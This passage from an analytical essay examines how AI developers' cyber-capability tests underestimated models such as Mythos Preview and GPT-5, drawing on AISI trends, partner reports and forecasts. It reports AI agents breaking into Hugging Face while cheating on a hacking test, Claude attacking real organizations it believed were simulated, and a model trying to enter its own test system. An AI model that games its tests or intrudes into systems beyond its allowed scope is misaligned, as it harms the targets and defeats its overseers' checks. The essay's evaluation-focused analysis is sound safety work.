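Commercial interests add to the problem, since XBOW and AISLE both sell the systems that they credited for their results. Developers have interests too, which since 2026 may favour dramatic claims as well as reassuring ones. A sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* complained that outsiders could not test the model and that it was unclear what people had contributed to its discoveries. The sceptic suspected hype but did not doubt all of the results.

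Companies that used Mythos Preview praised it. According to Epoch AI, Palo Alto Networks said that models including Mythos Preview had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, and Mozilla compared Mythos Preview to elite researchers, although it had found no new classes of flaw. But these companies were Anthropic's partners in the project. Their reports are useful evidence that the model worked but much weaker evidence of how far it surpassed older models, because most of the companies did not run a controlled comparison.

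The best remedy is to give every important model the same tests, whether or not the results are interesting. AISI comes closest to doing this. Its records for the easier hacking tasks go back to models from November 2022. According to AISI, no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so AISI's record fits Heelan's impression that o3 was the first model worth using on hard problems, and that impression was evidently not just the result of one lucky experiment.

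### Surprises and forecasts

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a hacking test. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model that OpenAI had not released. They used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in the two companies' systems.

In September an employee who works on agent security at OpenAI wrote, in a post that Willison quotes, that the staff were more than surprised by the models' hacking skills and their ability to work together in groups. The jumps were "so fast and so sudden that they created an extremely difficult problem", the employee wrote, because a company's people and habits take time to change.

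This is one person's account, and it concerns models inside the company as well as released ones, but it is strong evidence that OpenAI's own tests had not prepared the people responsible for containing its agents. OpenAI had by then been treating its leading models as High for months, so it had expected change in this direction, even if its staff were unprepared for how fast it came.

In December 2025, OpenAI publicly forecast that its coming models were likely to reach High for cybersecurity. It did not say when, but eight weeks later it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in that category. Axios noted that OpenAI had given a similar warning about biological weapons in June 2025 and had rated a product High the next month. OpenAI also decides the ratings, which makes both forecasts less impressive. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof that the model had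 reached that level, because it could not rule it out.

Anthropic was less accurate about how soon rivals would catch up. Claw Times, citing CNBC, reported that Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's red team, expected rivals to release systems comparable to Mythos Preview in 6 to 18 months. GPT-5.5 came close on AISI's tests within weeks, although AISI had used the earlier version of Mythos Preview. The open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on one exploitation test in under six months. Neither model matched Mythos Preview on everything, so the forecast was not clearly wrong, but its low end was probably too cautious.

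Outside forecasters also underestimated how quickly models were improving. AISI measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of hacking task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this doubled every 8 months, or grew about 2.8 times a year. In February 2026 it changed the estimate to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. According to AISI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than even the faster trend predicted. The institute had also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, though some of its tasks require 10 million.

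AISI sells no models and tests those of several companies, so commercial bias is unlikely to explain why its forecasts fell short. Progress was probably just hard to predict. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that Mythos Preview was roughly on trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed. But he also called developers' renewed ability to build larger models a break in the trend, and forecasters would have had to predict that too.

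### The record as a warning

The more worrying interpretation is that developers repeatedly released models without knowing what they could do, and could miss a truly dangerous skill in the same way. *The Elicitation Game* argues more generally that people have often discovered hidden abilities in models, sometimes long after release, yet regulation depends on accurate estimates of what models can do. Wei and colleagues add that testers who ignore cheap improvements to a model will underestimate the risk from real attackers, who have a strong incentive to make them.

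The cases support this argument better than the small number of outright contradictions suggests. Fang and colleagues needed only 91 lines of code to turn GPT-4 into an agent that could exploit known flaws, and XBOW needed eight days with GPT-5. De Moor and Ziegler guessed that OpenAI had put more effort into teaching GPT-5 to write long sequences of commands, which would help explain its success. If they were right, OpenAI had deliberately improved a skill useful for hacking, and its hacking tests had not shown the effect.

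Developers can also fail to notice what their models have already done. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs and found three previously unrecognized incidents in which Claude had acted against real organizations. According to Willison, the earliest was in April, about three months before the search. Anthropic had wrongly told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access.

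The times in the table measure how quickly someone published a result. A criminal or an intelligence agency that discovered the same skill would have kept it secret, so the first discovery may have come well before the first public one.

### The record as reassurance

Others think the skills were already visible. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that the ability shown in the break-in should not have surprised anyone. Several independent tests had already shown that the leading models could find new flaws, write exploits and combine them into longer attacks. AISI, for example, had described a model that was accidentally given an impossible challenge and tried to get into the testing system instead.

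Epoch AI published this argument the day after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, when it was easier to see which earlier results mattered. It conceded that the details would have been hard to predict. But the results it relied on were already public, so the argument is not only hindsight. Mowshowitz is harsher on those surprised by Mythos Preview, writing that they had been warned and refused to believe the warnings.

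OpenAI's caveats support this reading. De Moor and Ziegler quoted its warning about lower bounds and presented their result as an example, so they did not dispute OpenAI's assessment. The time between assessment and discovery fell from 13 months for GPT-4 to eight days for GPT-5. Most of the people who made the discoveries were friendly. Fang and colleagues showed OpenAI their results before publishing, and Heelan helped repair the kernel. OpenAI helped pay for Wei and colleagues' study of what developers' tests leave out.

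Developers also learned from how their models were used after release. OpenAI made its hacking tests more demanding in the months after XBOW's report, when people had already used GPT-5 on real software. OpenAI never said that XBOW had influenced the changes, and its own GPT-5 agent, Aardvark, may have influenced them more.

The weakness of this defence is that a lower bound doesn't show how much more skilled GPT-5 might be. OpenAI's warning would have been just as true whether XBOW had found a small improvement or an enormous one. A developer could make such a warning useful by estimating how much its model's score would rise with a better agent or ten times the budget, as Wei and colleagues did for their small model.

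Learning from release also depends on being able to correct mistakes afterwards, and developers cannot do that once people have downloaded an open-weight model. Even for hosted models, some risks begin before release. METR noted in the GPT-5 system card that if it had found serious dangers, the best time to act would already have passed when it received the model. The dangers it was looking for could arise while OpenAI was using the model internally, or if someone stole the weights before release.
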